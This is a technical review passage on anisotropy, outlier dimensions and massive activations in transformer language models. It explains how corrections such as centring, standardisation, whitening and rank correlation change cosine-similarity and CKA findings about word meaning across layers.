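### Artifact or function?

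If a few coordinates dominate similarity scores but hardly affect the model's predictions, researchers can discard them as a nuisance. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by using KL divergence to measure how much every coordinate in the last four layers affected the output. In the final layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine, called rogue dimensions, made almost no difference to the output. The mismatch between influence on the cosine and influence on the output was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions often mattered more to the output than ordinary coordinates, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

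Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They selected coordinates with unusually large LayerNorm parameters and set those parameters to zero in every layer. In BERT-base, this changed just 48 parameters out of 110 million, and the model's prediction loss (lower is better) rose from 2.30 to 4.53. In RoBERTa, it rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Disabling the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect. In XLNet, where the final-layer test had shown so little effect, disabling two coordinates in every layer raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4. Disabling one coordinate in the large version of GPT-2 raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, more than 300-fold.

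The two findings are compatible. A coordinate in the last layer affects only the output, while the same coordinate in an early layer is an input to every later layer. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling BERT's outliers in the last layer alone did little harm, and that the damage grew as they included earlier layers. The two teams also chose their coordinates by different criteria, so they may not have removed the same ones.

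It is less certain what these coordinates do. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the size of these coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa correlated with how often a token occurred in the training data. Tokens with large values in these coordinates also tended to attract attention from most other tokens. To test whether frequency was the cause, they trained three smaller BERT models from scratch. In a model trained on ordinary text, disabling the worst outlier lowered accuracy on a language-inference test from 79.6% to 66.9%. In another, trained on text in which they had replaced many common tokens with rare ones, disabling the worst outlier lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points.

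That supports the frequency explanation, but the model trained on altered text was also worse overall, at 76.8%, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference. A third model complicates the frequency explanation. It was trained on about a tenth as many separator tokens, which are among the most frequent, yet disabling its one outlier did even more damage, cutting accuracy to 47.4%.

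*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) also links outliers to word frequency, but in the last layer of newer models. Coordinates with extreme values at most tokens raise the scores of frequent words through the unembedding, and the other coordinates can override them when a different word comes next. But removing the outliers from BERT made it predict frequent tokens more often, the opposite of what this account would imply. The coordinates, layers and models differ, so one explanation may not cover both cases.

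There is very clear evidence that trained models depend on massive activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 13B to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. When they set them to their average values instead, perplexity stayed at 4.88, so the model performed just as well with these values held constant.

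A model may not need massive activations to perform well. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head to hold the constant bias explicitly. It performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making language modelling worse. The two often occur together, and they attribute this largely to where current designs place normalisation.

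In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) presents evidence against the theory that massive activations arise because the residual stream has to serve both as working memory and as the source of the final answer. Vemula built models with two streams, a scratch stream that layers could overwrite and a protected stream that layers could only add to. By the end of training, the unembedding read only the protected stream. Under the theory, that stream should have stayed free of outliers, but one formed there in models with 160 million and 290 million parameters.

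In the larger model, the top coordinate's average size was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard transformer. But at the first token it was 3.4 times its average size, while the standard model's top coordinate was about equally large at every token. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised this first-token ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the feature is probably functional, since it reappears wherever the model reads its answer from.

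This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The protected stream receives its content from the scratch stream through a map that starts out as a plain copy, and the outlier sat in the same coordinate in both, so the model may simply have copied it. Vemula also trained a comparison model that normalises queries and keys, and its top coordinate was only 0.13 times as large at the first token as on average. All the larger models had similar perplexities (55.4 to 57.7), so a model of this size can evidently do without an outlier tied to the first token. The experiment does count against the theory that a separate answer channel would make outliers disappear.

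The results suggest that trained models depend on these coordinates, but that other designs can serve the same function without them. For similarity analysis, it matters more whether the values carry information about the input. Llama 2's massive activations carry almost none that the model uses, since constants can replace them, so a cosine determined mostly by these values reveals little about content. The values of BERT's outlier coordinates, however, vary with token frequency, so a researcher who discards them also discards that information.

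## Which corrections exist, and what does each assume?

A layer's hidden states can have a mean far from the origin, a few coordinates with a very large spread, or both. Most corrections address only one of these problems, so two corrections can give different results on the same data. The differences are easy to calculate for an artificial layer with one extreme coordinate.

Suppose a model's hidden states have 768 independent coordinates. One coordinate has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 30, and the other 767 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared length of the mean vector is 60² = 3,600, and the total variance is 30² + 767 = 1,667. The expected cosine between unrelated tokens is therefore about 3,600/(3,600 + 1,667), or 0.68.

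### Subtracting the random-pair baseline

The simplest correction leaves the vectors alone and adjusts the score. Ethayarajh took the average cosine between occurrences of the same word, called its self-similarity, and subtracted the layer's random-pair baseline $A_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}^*_\ell(w) = \mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w) - A_\ell .$$

Unrelated pairs now score zero on average, as they should. But related pairs end up on a scale that shrinks as the baseline rises. To see this, write each hidden state as the layer's mean $\mu$ plus a deviation. If all hidden states have similar lengths and the deviations have no systematic component along the mean, the raw cosine is approximately

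$$\cos(h,h') \approx b + (1-b)\,c ,$$

where $b$ is the baseline and $c$ is the cosine between the two deviations, which is the similarity after centring. Subtracting $b$ leaves $(1-b)c$ instead of $c$.

Suppose that the centred similarity is 0.5 in every layer. In an early layer with a baseline of 0.2, the raw cosine is 0.60, and subtracting the baseline gives 0.40. In a late layer with a baseline of 0.9, the raw cosine is 0.95, and subtraction gives 0.05. The adjusted score falls to an eighth of its earlier value even though the centred similarity is unchanged. Subtraction can therefore create a false decline with depth in any model whose baseline rises across layers.

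Dividing by the remaining range corrects the scale:

$$c \approx \frac{\cos(h,h') - b}{1-b} .$$

Dividing by one minus the baseline also magnifies measurement errors. An error of 0.01 in the raw cosine grows to 0.1 with a baseline of 0.9, and to 1 with a baseline of 0.99. Neither version helps with an extreme coordinate, because both change every score in a layer in the same way and leave the order of the pairs unchanged.

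### Centring

Centring removes the shared mean from the vectors themselves:

$$\tilde h = h - \mu_\ell, \qquad \mu_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(x_i) ,$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the tokens of a reference sample. In the artificial layer, the expected cosine between unrelated tokens drops from 0.68 to 0. However, the extreme coordinate still has 900/1,667, or 54%, of the variance.

Two tokens that both lie one standard deviation above that coordinate's mean have a cosine of about 0.54, or about −0.54 if one lies the same distance below the mean instead. The other 767 coordinates typically shift these values by 0.02. If all coordinates follow normal distributions, the extreme coordinate accounts for more than 99% of the variance in cosine between pairs.

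Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean made the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet more isotropic, as measured by cosine similarity, but one to three coordinates still determined which pairs looked similar.

The result of centring also depends on the reference sample. If all the texts are news articles, the mean includes whatever news articles have in common, and centring removes that too. A very small sample also distorts the similarities. If five vectors have equal lengths after their own mean is subtracted, their average pairwise cosine is −0.25, whatever they represent. A mean from a large and varied corpus avoids both problems, but texts that differ from that corpus will still share an offset after centring.

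### Standardisation

Standardisation also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} .$$

Every coordinate now has a variance of 1. In the artificial layer, the extreme coordinate's share falls from 54% to 1/768 (0.13%), the same as every other coordinate's.

Standardisation works only if the large spread lies along individual coordinates. Rotating the artificial layer so that the extreme direction runs diagonally through all 768 coordinates preserves the distances and angles between the centred vectors, but gives each coordinate a variance of 2.17. Standardisation then divides every coordinate by the same number, so the extreme direction still accounts for 54% of the variance.

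Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object to standardisation for this reason. They argue that the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so dividing each by its standard deviation adds an unjustified assumption, and that centring is enough to make cosine similarity valid. The coordinates are arbitrary as a matter of geometry, but in trained models extreme values do appear in individual coordinates, such as coordinates 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B, so the assumption often fits. Centring is not enough in the artificial layer, where the cosines still depend on one coordinate afterwards.

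Standardisation can also magnify noise, because it gives a coordinate that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot, even if the small variations are meaningless.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared the corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, then correlated the similarities of 4,577 word pairs with the ratings. Standardisation worked best and improved on the raw cosine everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped substantially in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Human ratings are a reasonable test of whether similarities reflect word meaning, but a correction that improves the match may still remove information about grammar or position.

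### Removing or equalising principal components

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which centred data vary most, so it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed subtracting the mean and then deleting the top few components $u_1, \dots, u_D$ from each vector:

$$h' = \tilde h - \sum_{i=1}^{D} (u_i \cdot \tilde h)\,u_i .$$

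"All-but-the-Top" developed a correction for static word vectors such as Word2Vec and GloVe, which subtracts their mean and removes their top $D$ principal components. The paper suggested setting $D$ to about one hundredth of the number of coordinates. In its experiments, similarities between the processed vectors agreed better with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons. The paper computed the components from the whole vocabulary and noted that components from a single dataset could encode what its texts have in common, such as being headlines or tweets.

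For a layer with 768 coordinates, the rule suggests removing seven or eight components. The artificial layer has only one extreme direction. Removing it solves the problem but also destroys any information it held, and removing the other components discards ordinary variation. In real transformers, the method was sensitive to $D$, the number of components removed. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven and found poor agreement with human ratings in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing one gave better results in RoBERTa, but no value of $D$ significantly improved GPT-2's last layer.

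Whitening keeps every component but gives them all the same variance:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu) ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Unlike standardisation, whitening handles the rotated version of the artificial layer. It assumes that the amount of variance in a direction has no bearing on its importance, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, dispute. They found that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large components. Whitening makes a match in those components count no more than a match in the smallest ones.

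Whitening also needs many more tokens than coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps, including every measure computed on whitened data, gives the same result for all representations once there are at least as many coordinates as inputs. For example, if 500 linearly independent hidden states with 768 coordinates are whitened using their own mean and covariance, every pair has the same cosine, −1/499. There are enough coordinates for whitening to place all the tokens at equal distances from one another, which erases their original similarities.

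### Rank correlation

Another option is to keep the vectors but replace the cosine. Spearman's rank correlation sorts the coordinates of each vector by value and compares their ranks. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - r'_i)^2}{d\,(d^2-1)} ,$$

where $r_i$ and $r'_i$ are the ranks of coordinate $i$ in the two vectors and $d$ is the number of coordinates. A value of 60 counts no more than a value of 4 if both rank first. In the artificial layer, the extreme coordinate almost always ranks first, which gives it 0.4% of the squared rank deviations, about three times an equal share.

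*Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (Zhelezniak, Savkov et al., 2019) recommends rank correlation for word vectors with outliers. It shows that for common word vectors, cosine similarity is practically the same as Pearson correlation, which is sensitive to extreme values. Unlike most other corrections, ranking needs no reference corpus, but without one it can't remove a mean that is spread over many coordinates. If coordinates have different averages, they will fall in a similar order for every token, so unrelated tokens will have a positive rank correlation. In Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, ranking improved agreement with human ratings in all layers of all models, though often by less than standardisation did.

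The table shows how each method affects the artificial layer. The last column is the extreme coordinate's share of the average squared length of a vector or, for rank correlation, of the squared rank deviations.

| Method | Expected similarity of unrelated tokens | Share of the extreme coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.68 | 85% |
| Subtracting the baseline | 0 | 85% |
| Centring | 0 | 54% |
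| Standardisation | 0 | 0.13% |
| Whitening | 0 | 0.13% |
| Removing the top component | 0 | 0% |
| Rank correlation | 0.004 | 0.4% |

### Centred kernel alignment

Cosine similarity compares two vectors, but researchers often want to compare two whole layers, which may encode the same information along different directions. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, compares the relations among inputs. Let $X$ be a table with one row for each input and one column for each coordinate of the first layer, and let $Y$ be the same for the second layer. After centring the columns, $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first layer, and $YY^\top$ does so for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two tables, each treated as one long vector:

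$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if both layers arrange the inputs in the same way. It doesn't change if someone rotates a layer or multiplies all its values by the same number.

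CKA includes centring, which can give the impression that it is safe from anisotropy. But it doesn't equalise the spread. In terms of principal components,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\lambda'_j\,(v_i\cdot v'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}} ,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along component $i$ of the first layer and $v_i$ describes how the inputs are spread along it. The primed symbols refer to the second layer. Each match between components counts in proportion to the product of their variances.

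This weighting makes CKA even more sensitive to an extreme coordinate than centred cosine similarity. If two copies of the artificial layer share the values of the extreme coordinate but are unrelated in the other 767, their CKA with enough inputs is 900²/(900² + 767), or 0.999. After standardisation, it is 1/768, or about 0.001. A CKA close to 1 may therefore mean only that two layers share the values of a single coordinate.

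Experiments give some support for weighting by variance, but the case is much weaker for transformers than for image networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten identical image networks from different starting points and tested whether each layer was most similar to its counterpart in the other networks. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. Canonical correlation analysis, which is closely related to CKA on whitened data, did so at most 10.6% of the time. In transformers, this advantage disappeared. Every method identified corresponding layers more often than chance, and one version of canonical correlation did slightly better than most others.

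Large variance can also hide a real similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers a representation and a copy with strong random noise added, and derives an upper limit on their CKA of the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the original signal and $P$ is the number of inputs. For a 10-dimensional signal and 1,000 inputs, this limit is about 0.1, even though both representations contain the full signal.

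A few outliers can also distort similarity scores. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), moving 2% of the data points far enough reduced CKA almost to zero, even though the other 98% were identical in both sets. Measures based on the order of distances resisted this because their error depends on how many points move, not how far.

CKA values also depend on the input texts, so *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) reports only changes in CKA within a fixed dataset. When there are few inputs, unrelated representations can score well above zero. A permutation null can reveal this bias, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses it.

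### Dropping the first token and normalising lengths

Massive activations require a correction at the level of tokens. When averaging a text of $T$ tokens, a researcher can leave out the first one or divide every hidden state by its length:

$$\bar h_{\text{drop}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} h_t, \qquad \bar h_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{h_t}{\lVert h_t\rVert} .$$

Dropping the first token assumes that massive activations occur nowhere else, which is false for Llama 2 7B. It also removes the first token of the text itself from the average, unless the tokenizer adds a start token before each text.

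Normalising each token's vector to unit length stops long vectors from dominating, whatever their position. In a 50-token text, the first token then has 2% of the weight, however long its vector was. The correction assumes that length carries no relevant information. It doesn't change the direction of any vector, so the shared mean and the extreme coordinates of ordinary tokens remain, and cosines between individual tokens stay the same.

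The order of the steps matters because massive activations can distort the mean used for centring. Suppose that in texts of 100 tokens, one coordinate is 2,622 at the first token and close to 0 everywhere else. Its mean is about 26, so centring gives every other token a value of about −26 in that coordinate. If those tokens' vectors otherwise have a length of 20 and point in unrelated directions, centring raises their expected cosine from 0 to 0.63, creating the anisotropy it was meant to remove. Excluding the first token before computing the mean prevents this.

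Normalising before centring also limits the influence of long vectors on the mean, but centring first may suit other data. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) centred the unembedding vectors first because they found that this preserved statistical properties related to token probabilities.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show how much such choices can change a result. They averaged the hidden states within each of 10,000 texts, compared all pairs of layers by CKA and combined the scores into one number. The table gives the percentage by which this number falls below a reference for layers with unrelated updates. A higher percentage means the layers are more alike. The second column shows how many times longer than normal the first token's vector becomes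 at its peak.

| Model | Length of first token | No control | Second token only | Tokens normalised | Top component removed | Top three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | 11 | −17.0 | 41.6 | 34.4 | 31.4 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 23.9 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 38.6 | 35.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 | 21.1 | 33.4 | 42.0 | 34.8 | 33.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 41.2 | 34.5 | 41.1 | 36.4 | 33.5 |
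| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 | 40.9 | 16.4 | 44.3 | 39.2 | 35.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 10 | 28.3 | −6.5 | 30.1 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

Normalising the tokens hardly changes the result for OLMo-2-7B, whose first token does not have an unusually large norm. It nearly doubles the values for Llama and Mistral, and it reverses the sign for Gemma-3-12b. Without controls, Gemma looked like an exception among the sixteen models tested, but it was similar to the rest once its tokens were normalised.

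The control with the second token is harder to interpret. Gahtan and colleagues replaced the average over the text with the hidden state of that token alone, so this control removes nearly all the context along with the first token. The large changes in Qwen3.5-9B and Pythia-70M may come from the lost context.

### Centring and the stability of sparse autoencoders

A dispute about sparse autoencoders shows what centring can and can't settle. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn noticeably different dictionaries. This makes it doubtful that the directions, which researchers often interpret as concepts, are real parts of the model.

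In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal autoencoders, in which every direction must be a weighted average of cluster centres computed from the data. They reported that dictionaries from separate training runs agreed much better. The usual test of agreement pairs up the directions of two dictionaries and averages the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) across the pairs.

Brzozowski and Chung found that, without centring, this test makes any method that keeps its directions near the cluster centres appear more stable than it is. Centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in layer 6 of Pythia-160m, and from 0.298 to −0.001 in a vision model. The average was also zero in the artificial layer with its one dominant coordinate, so the value of 0.002 does not show that the centres point evenly in all directions.

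With centred data, the distance between two archetypal dictionaries from Pythia was 0.170, still lower than the 0.200 for ordinary autoencoders with random starting points, so centring alone did not overturn the original result. The more serious flaw was that both archetypal runs started from the same dictionary. When Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary autoencoders this shared start, the distance fell to 0.112. When they gave archetypal autoencoders different starts, the dictionaries converged more slowly than ordinary ones, reaching a distance of about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary ones.

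These experiments are strong evidence that the reported stability came from the shared starting point. However, they cover only one layer of a small language model and one class of images, and Brzozowski and Chung did not try other training settings, so the archetypal constraint might still help elsewhere. Brzozowski and Chung also state that their main conclusion does not depend on the criticism of the cosine. Centring showed that the score was inflated, but identifying the cause of the agreement required changing the experiment.

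### What a correction can throw away

Timkey and van Schijndel consider corrections such as standardisation a prerequisite for any similarity analysis of these models. Others object that the large directions may contain information the model uses. Mu and Viswanath themselves found that the top two components of word vectors largely encode word frequency. According to *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024), the hidden states of modern transformers encode frequency in a similar way.

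Word frequency is a nuisance when comparing the meanings of "car" and "automobile", but it is useful in some other tasks. *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2020) points out that search systems need it to distinguish content words from words like "the". In *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019), removing the top components improved word similarity scores but did not help with sentence classification or translation, which the paper attributes to lost grammatical information. Some extreme coordinates also respond to full stops and to the first position, so suppressing them would remove some of the information that a study of punctuation or word order is meant to examine.

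In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then classified each text only by whether its value on the highest-variance coordinate was above a threshold. For film reviews, this one coordinate of GPT-2 reached 91.7%, compared with 91.8% for the full model. Averaged over the five tasks, using one coordinate instead of the full model reduced performance by 2.9% in GPT-2, but by 16.3% in BERT and 19.2% in RoBERTa.

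This is a good reason not to correct GPT-2 by default after the extra training, because deleting the coordinate would discard a value that can classify the texts almost as well as the full model does. The distinction might survive elsewhere in the vector, since Rudman and colleagues found that several single coordinates can carry information about a task. Standardisation would keep the coordinate's values but give them only 1/768 of the weight in a cosine. The result does not show that the coordinate contained the same information before the extra training, which rewards a model for making the answer easy to read.

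The right correction depends on the question. There is good reason to reduce the influence of frequency and position when asking whether two layers encode similar word meanings, but not when studying everything the model represents. If a result appears only with one correction, it is also about the directions that correction removes or strengthens.

Papers differ in how they use these corrections. Adler and colleagues centre the data for every measure they report but deal with extreme coordinates only in an appendix, where leaving those coordinates out improves their predictions. Gahtan and colleagues keep the uncorrected average as their main result and use the controls to test it. These examples can't show how common controls are. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their data, but Brzozowski and Chung found neither standardisation nor centring in the released code, so a count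 based on methods sections could be too high.

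## Do words become more context-specific and less meaningful in later layers?

Two early studies used cosine similarity to track how a word's representation changes across a model's layers. Ethayarajh concluded that a word's hidden states depend more on the surrounding sentence in later layers. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, found that BERT's first few layers agreed best with human judgements of word meaning and that agreement then dropped sharply. Timkey and van Schijndel retested both results after correcting for rogue dimensions. In the four models they studied, the increase in context dependence became much weaker, and the drop in agreement with human judgements largely disappeared.

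### Three measures of context-specificity

Ethayarajh took words that occurred in at least five different contexts and measured their self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's hidden states in different sentences. For a word $w$ with $n$ occurrences $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j \ne k}\cos\big(h_\ell(x_j), h_\ell(x_k)\big) .$$

If "dog" has the same vector in every sentence, its self-similarity is 1. Intra-sentence similarity compares the words of one sentence $s$ with their average, $\bar s_\ell$:

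$$\mathrm{IntraSim}_\ell(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(\bar s_\ell, h_\ell(x_i)\big) ,$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are now the words of the sentence. The third measure, maximum explainable variance, is the share of a word's variation that lies along a single direction. It is the same ratio that Razzhigaev and colleagues later used, $\sigma_1^2/\sum_i \sigma_i^2$, but computed from the hidden states of one word, without first subtracting their mean. Ethayarajh meant this as an upper limit on how well one fixed vector could replace them all.

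After subtracting a random-word baseline from each measure, Ethayarajh found that self-similarity fell with depth in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, almost to zero in GPT-2's last layer. Words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest self-similarity, although they have few meanings. Words in the same sentence became more alike with depth in ELMo and mostly less alike in BERT, while in GPT-2 they were hardly more alike than random words. Maximum explainable variance averaged less than 5% in every layer, so Ethayarajh inferred that the models do not simply choose among a few fixed vectors, one for each sense of a word.

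The measures cause problems for all three results. Subtracting a rising baseline can create a decline, and adjusted self-similarity can never exceed one minus the baseline. Timkey and van Schijndel estimate a baseline of 0.885 for GPT-2's last layer, which limits adjusted self-similarity to at most 0.115, so a score near zero was almost inevitable.

For intra-sentence similarity, the baseline is on a different scale from the score. If $n$ vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of $c$, their average cosine with their own mean is

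$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}} .$$

Ten unrelated words with $c = 0$ score 0.32, because each word is compared with a mean that includes it. Ethayarajh's baseline, the average cosine between random pairs, is 0 in this case, so the adjusted score is also 0.32. With $c = 0.9$, the raw score is 0.95 and the adjusted score is only 0.05. The adjusted score therefore falls as anisotropy rises, even if words in a sentence are never more alike than random words. GPT-2's values near zero are lower than this formula predicts, perhaps because the very long vector of the first token dominates the sentence average.

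The 5% result does not seem to match the definition. In ELMo's input layer, a word has the same vector in every sentence, so one direction explains everything and the formula gives 1. Yet Ethayarajh reports averages below 5% for all layers of ELMo, even before subtracting the baseline. The low values would make sense if the software first subtracted each word's average vector, as principal component analysis normally does. In that case, they measure variation around the average, not how well the average could represent the word.

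### Context-specificity without the rogue dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the first two measures on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, with all 768 coordinates and again without the five that contributed most to the average cosine. With all coordinates, they reproduced the finding that occurrences of the same word in GPT-2 and XLNet looked no more alike than random tokens. Most of the patterns changed when they removed the five coordinates.

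| Pattern in Ethayarajh's results | After removing five coordinates |
|---|---|
| Random words have a high cosine similarity, especially in late layers | At most 0.25 in any layer, and similar across layers |
| Occurrences of a word are almost unrelated in GPT-2's last layer | Self-similarity is high in all layers of all models |
| Words in a sentence become less alike in BERT's upper layers | They become more alike with depth |
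| Words in a sentence are no more alike than random words in GPT-2 | They become more alike with depth |
| One direction explains less than 5% of a word's variance | Not retested |

The claim that GPT-2's last layer is almost completely context-specific does not hold. Self-similarity could still decline moderately across layers while staying high in every layer.

Bommasani and colleagues found some indirect evidence for such a decline. They averaged each word's hidden states over many sentences, and the best layer moved later as they added sentences. On one set of ratings, the best layer of BERT-large was layer 1 with 100,000 sentences in total, layer 6 with 500,000 and layer 15 with a million. They concluded that hidden states in later layers vary more around a word's average, so it takes more sentences to estimate that average well. However, they did not remove the rogue dimensions, which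 could cause part of the variation.

High self-similarity also shows only that a layer preserves a word's identity, not necessarily its meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the two separately and reports that further training to improve embeddings does not remove the influence of surface form.

### Do final layers lose word meaning?

To test how well the vectors capture word meaning, Bommasani and colleagues ranked word pairs by the cosine between their averaged vectors and compared the ranking with human ratings. The four datasets, RG65, WS353, SimLex999 and SimVerb3500, together contain 2,005 words. With 100,000 sentences, the best layer of BERT-base was layer 1 for two datasets and layer 3 for the other two. They deliberately left the vectors uncorrected.

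To compare corrections, Timkey and van Schijndel used ratings from the same four datasets. They excluded words that occurred in too few sentences, which left 1,894 words. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the ratings, averaged across the datasets, first with the raw cosine and then with each of four corrections.

| Correction | Agreement with human ratings |
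|---|---|
| Standardisation | Best overall; higher than the raw cosine except in BERT's early layers |
| Centring only | Much higher in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Centring and removing seven principal components | Generally higher, but still poor in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
| Rank correlation of coordinates | Higher in all layers, though often less so than with standardisation |

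After suitable correction, later layers agreed with the ratings at least as well as middle layers did. The hidden states were the same before and after correction, so the apparent loss of meaning came from measuring similarity with raw cosine.

This is strong evidence about a word's general meaning, but it doesn't show that the last layer preserves the sense a word has in a particular sentence. The raters saw each pair of words without context, and averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of what context adds. So hidden states could vary more from sentence to sentence in later layers while their average still reflects the word's general meaning. The average across datasets also gives the 65 noun pairs in RG65 as much weight as the thousands of verb pairs in SimVerb3500.

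### Removing outliers from multilingual models

If rogue dimensions hide similarities in meaning, removing them should also make it easier to match sentences across languages. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023). They studied XLM-R and mBERT, which are multilingual relatives of RoBERTa and BERT, and a multilingual S-BERT model, a version of XLM-R trained further on translated sentences. In layer 8 of XLM-R, random sentences had an average cosine of 0.92, and coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77 of it.

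The main test used Tatoeba, a collection of sentences in 36 languages. It matched each sentence to the English sentence with the most similar average hidden state in layer 8 and counted how often the match was the correct translation. Besides removing coordinates, the paper tests whitening and a method that divides the sentences into clusters, then centres each cluster and removes its main directions.

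| Correction | XLM-R | mBERT | Multilingual S-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 37.5% | 85.2% |
| Coordinate 588 removed | 53.0% | – | – |
| 18 large coordinates removed | 60.1% | – | – |
| Cluster-based correction | 69.0% | 45.8% | 86.4% |
| Whitening | 70.0% | 45.1% | 87.4% |

Coordinate 588 accounts for more than four fifths of XLM-R's average cosine, but removing it improved accuracy by less than three points. This is probably because its value is similar in most sentences, so it raises all scores without changing their order much. Whitening helped far more, but still left XLM-R 15 points behind the uncorrected S-BERT model. Hämmerl and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to languages occupying different regions of the space. Plots showed Arabic and English sentences almost completely separated in XLM-R, and correcting for anisotropy only partly reduces this separation.

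The benefit also depends on the task. On BUCC, where many sentences have no translation, removing the 18 coordinates raised XLM-R's score from 59.1 to 64.4, but removing only coordinate 306 lowered it to 58.0. On a test of graded similarity between sentences in different languages, whitening improved XLM-R's agreement with human ratings but slightly reduced S-BERT's. Hämmerl and colleagues ran their translation search on a single layer, so these results support correcting the vectors but do not show how meaning changes with depth.

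A model with more isotropic vectors does not necessarily perform better. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, tried three ways of making models more isotropic during fine-tuning and found no consistent gain. In German-to-English translation, one method made the output embeddings almost perfectly isotropic but lowered the score from 22.8 to 16.3. Corrections for anisotropy make cosine similarity more informative to researchers, but they may not improve the model's performance.

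### Evidence from newer decoders

The direct evidence against both original claims comes only from models of the BERT and GPT-2 generation. Studies of newer decoders have used different tests or left out the crucial correction, which is to remove rogue dimensions. Feng and colleagues did not remove them when they studied two Llama versions that can attend to later tokens. They found that words in the same sentence became more alike with depth, but so did random words.

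*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that a cosine-based score for lexical identity falls from 0.735 to 0.290 across GPT-2's layers. In LLaMA-2-13B, the score drops from 0.911 to 0.262 by layer 10, climbs to 0.476 by layer 20 and ends at 0.261. If the score tracks context-specificity, words do not become steadily more context-specific in this larger model.

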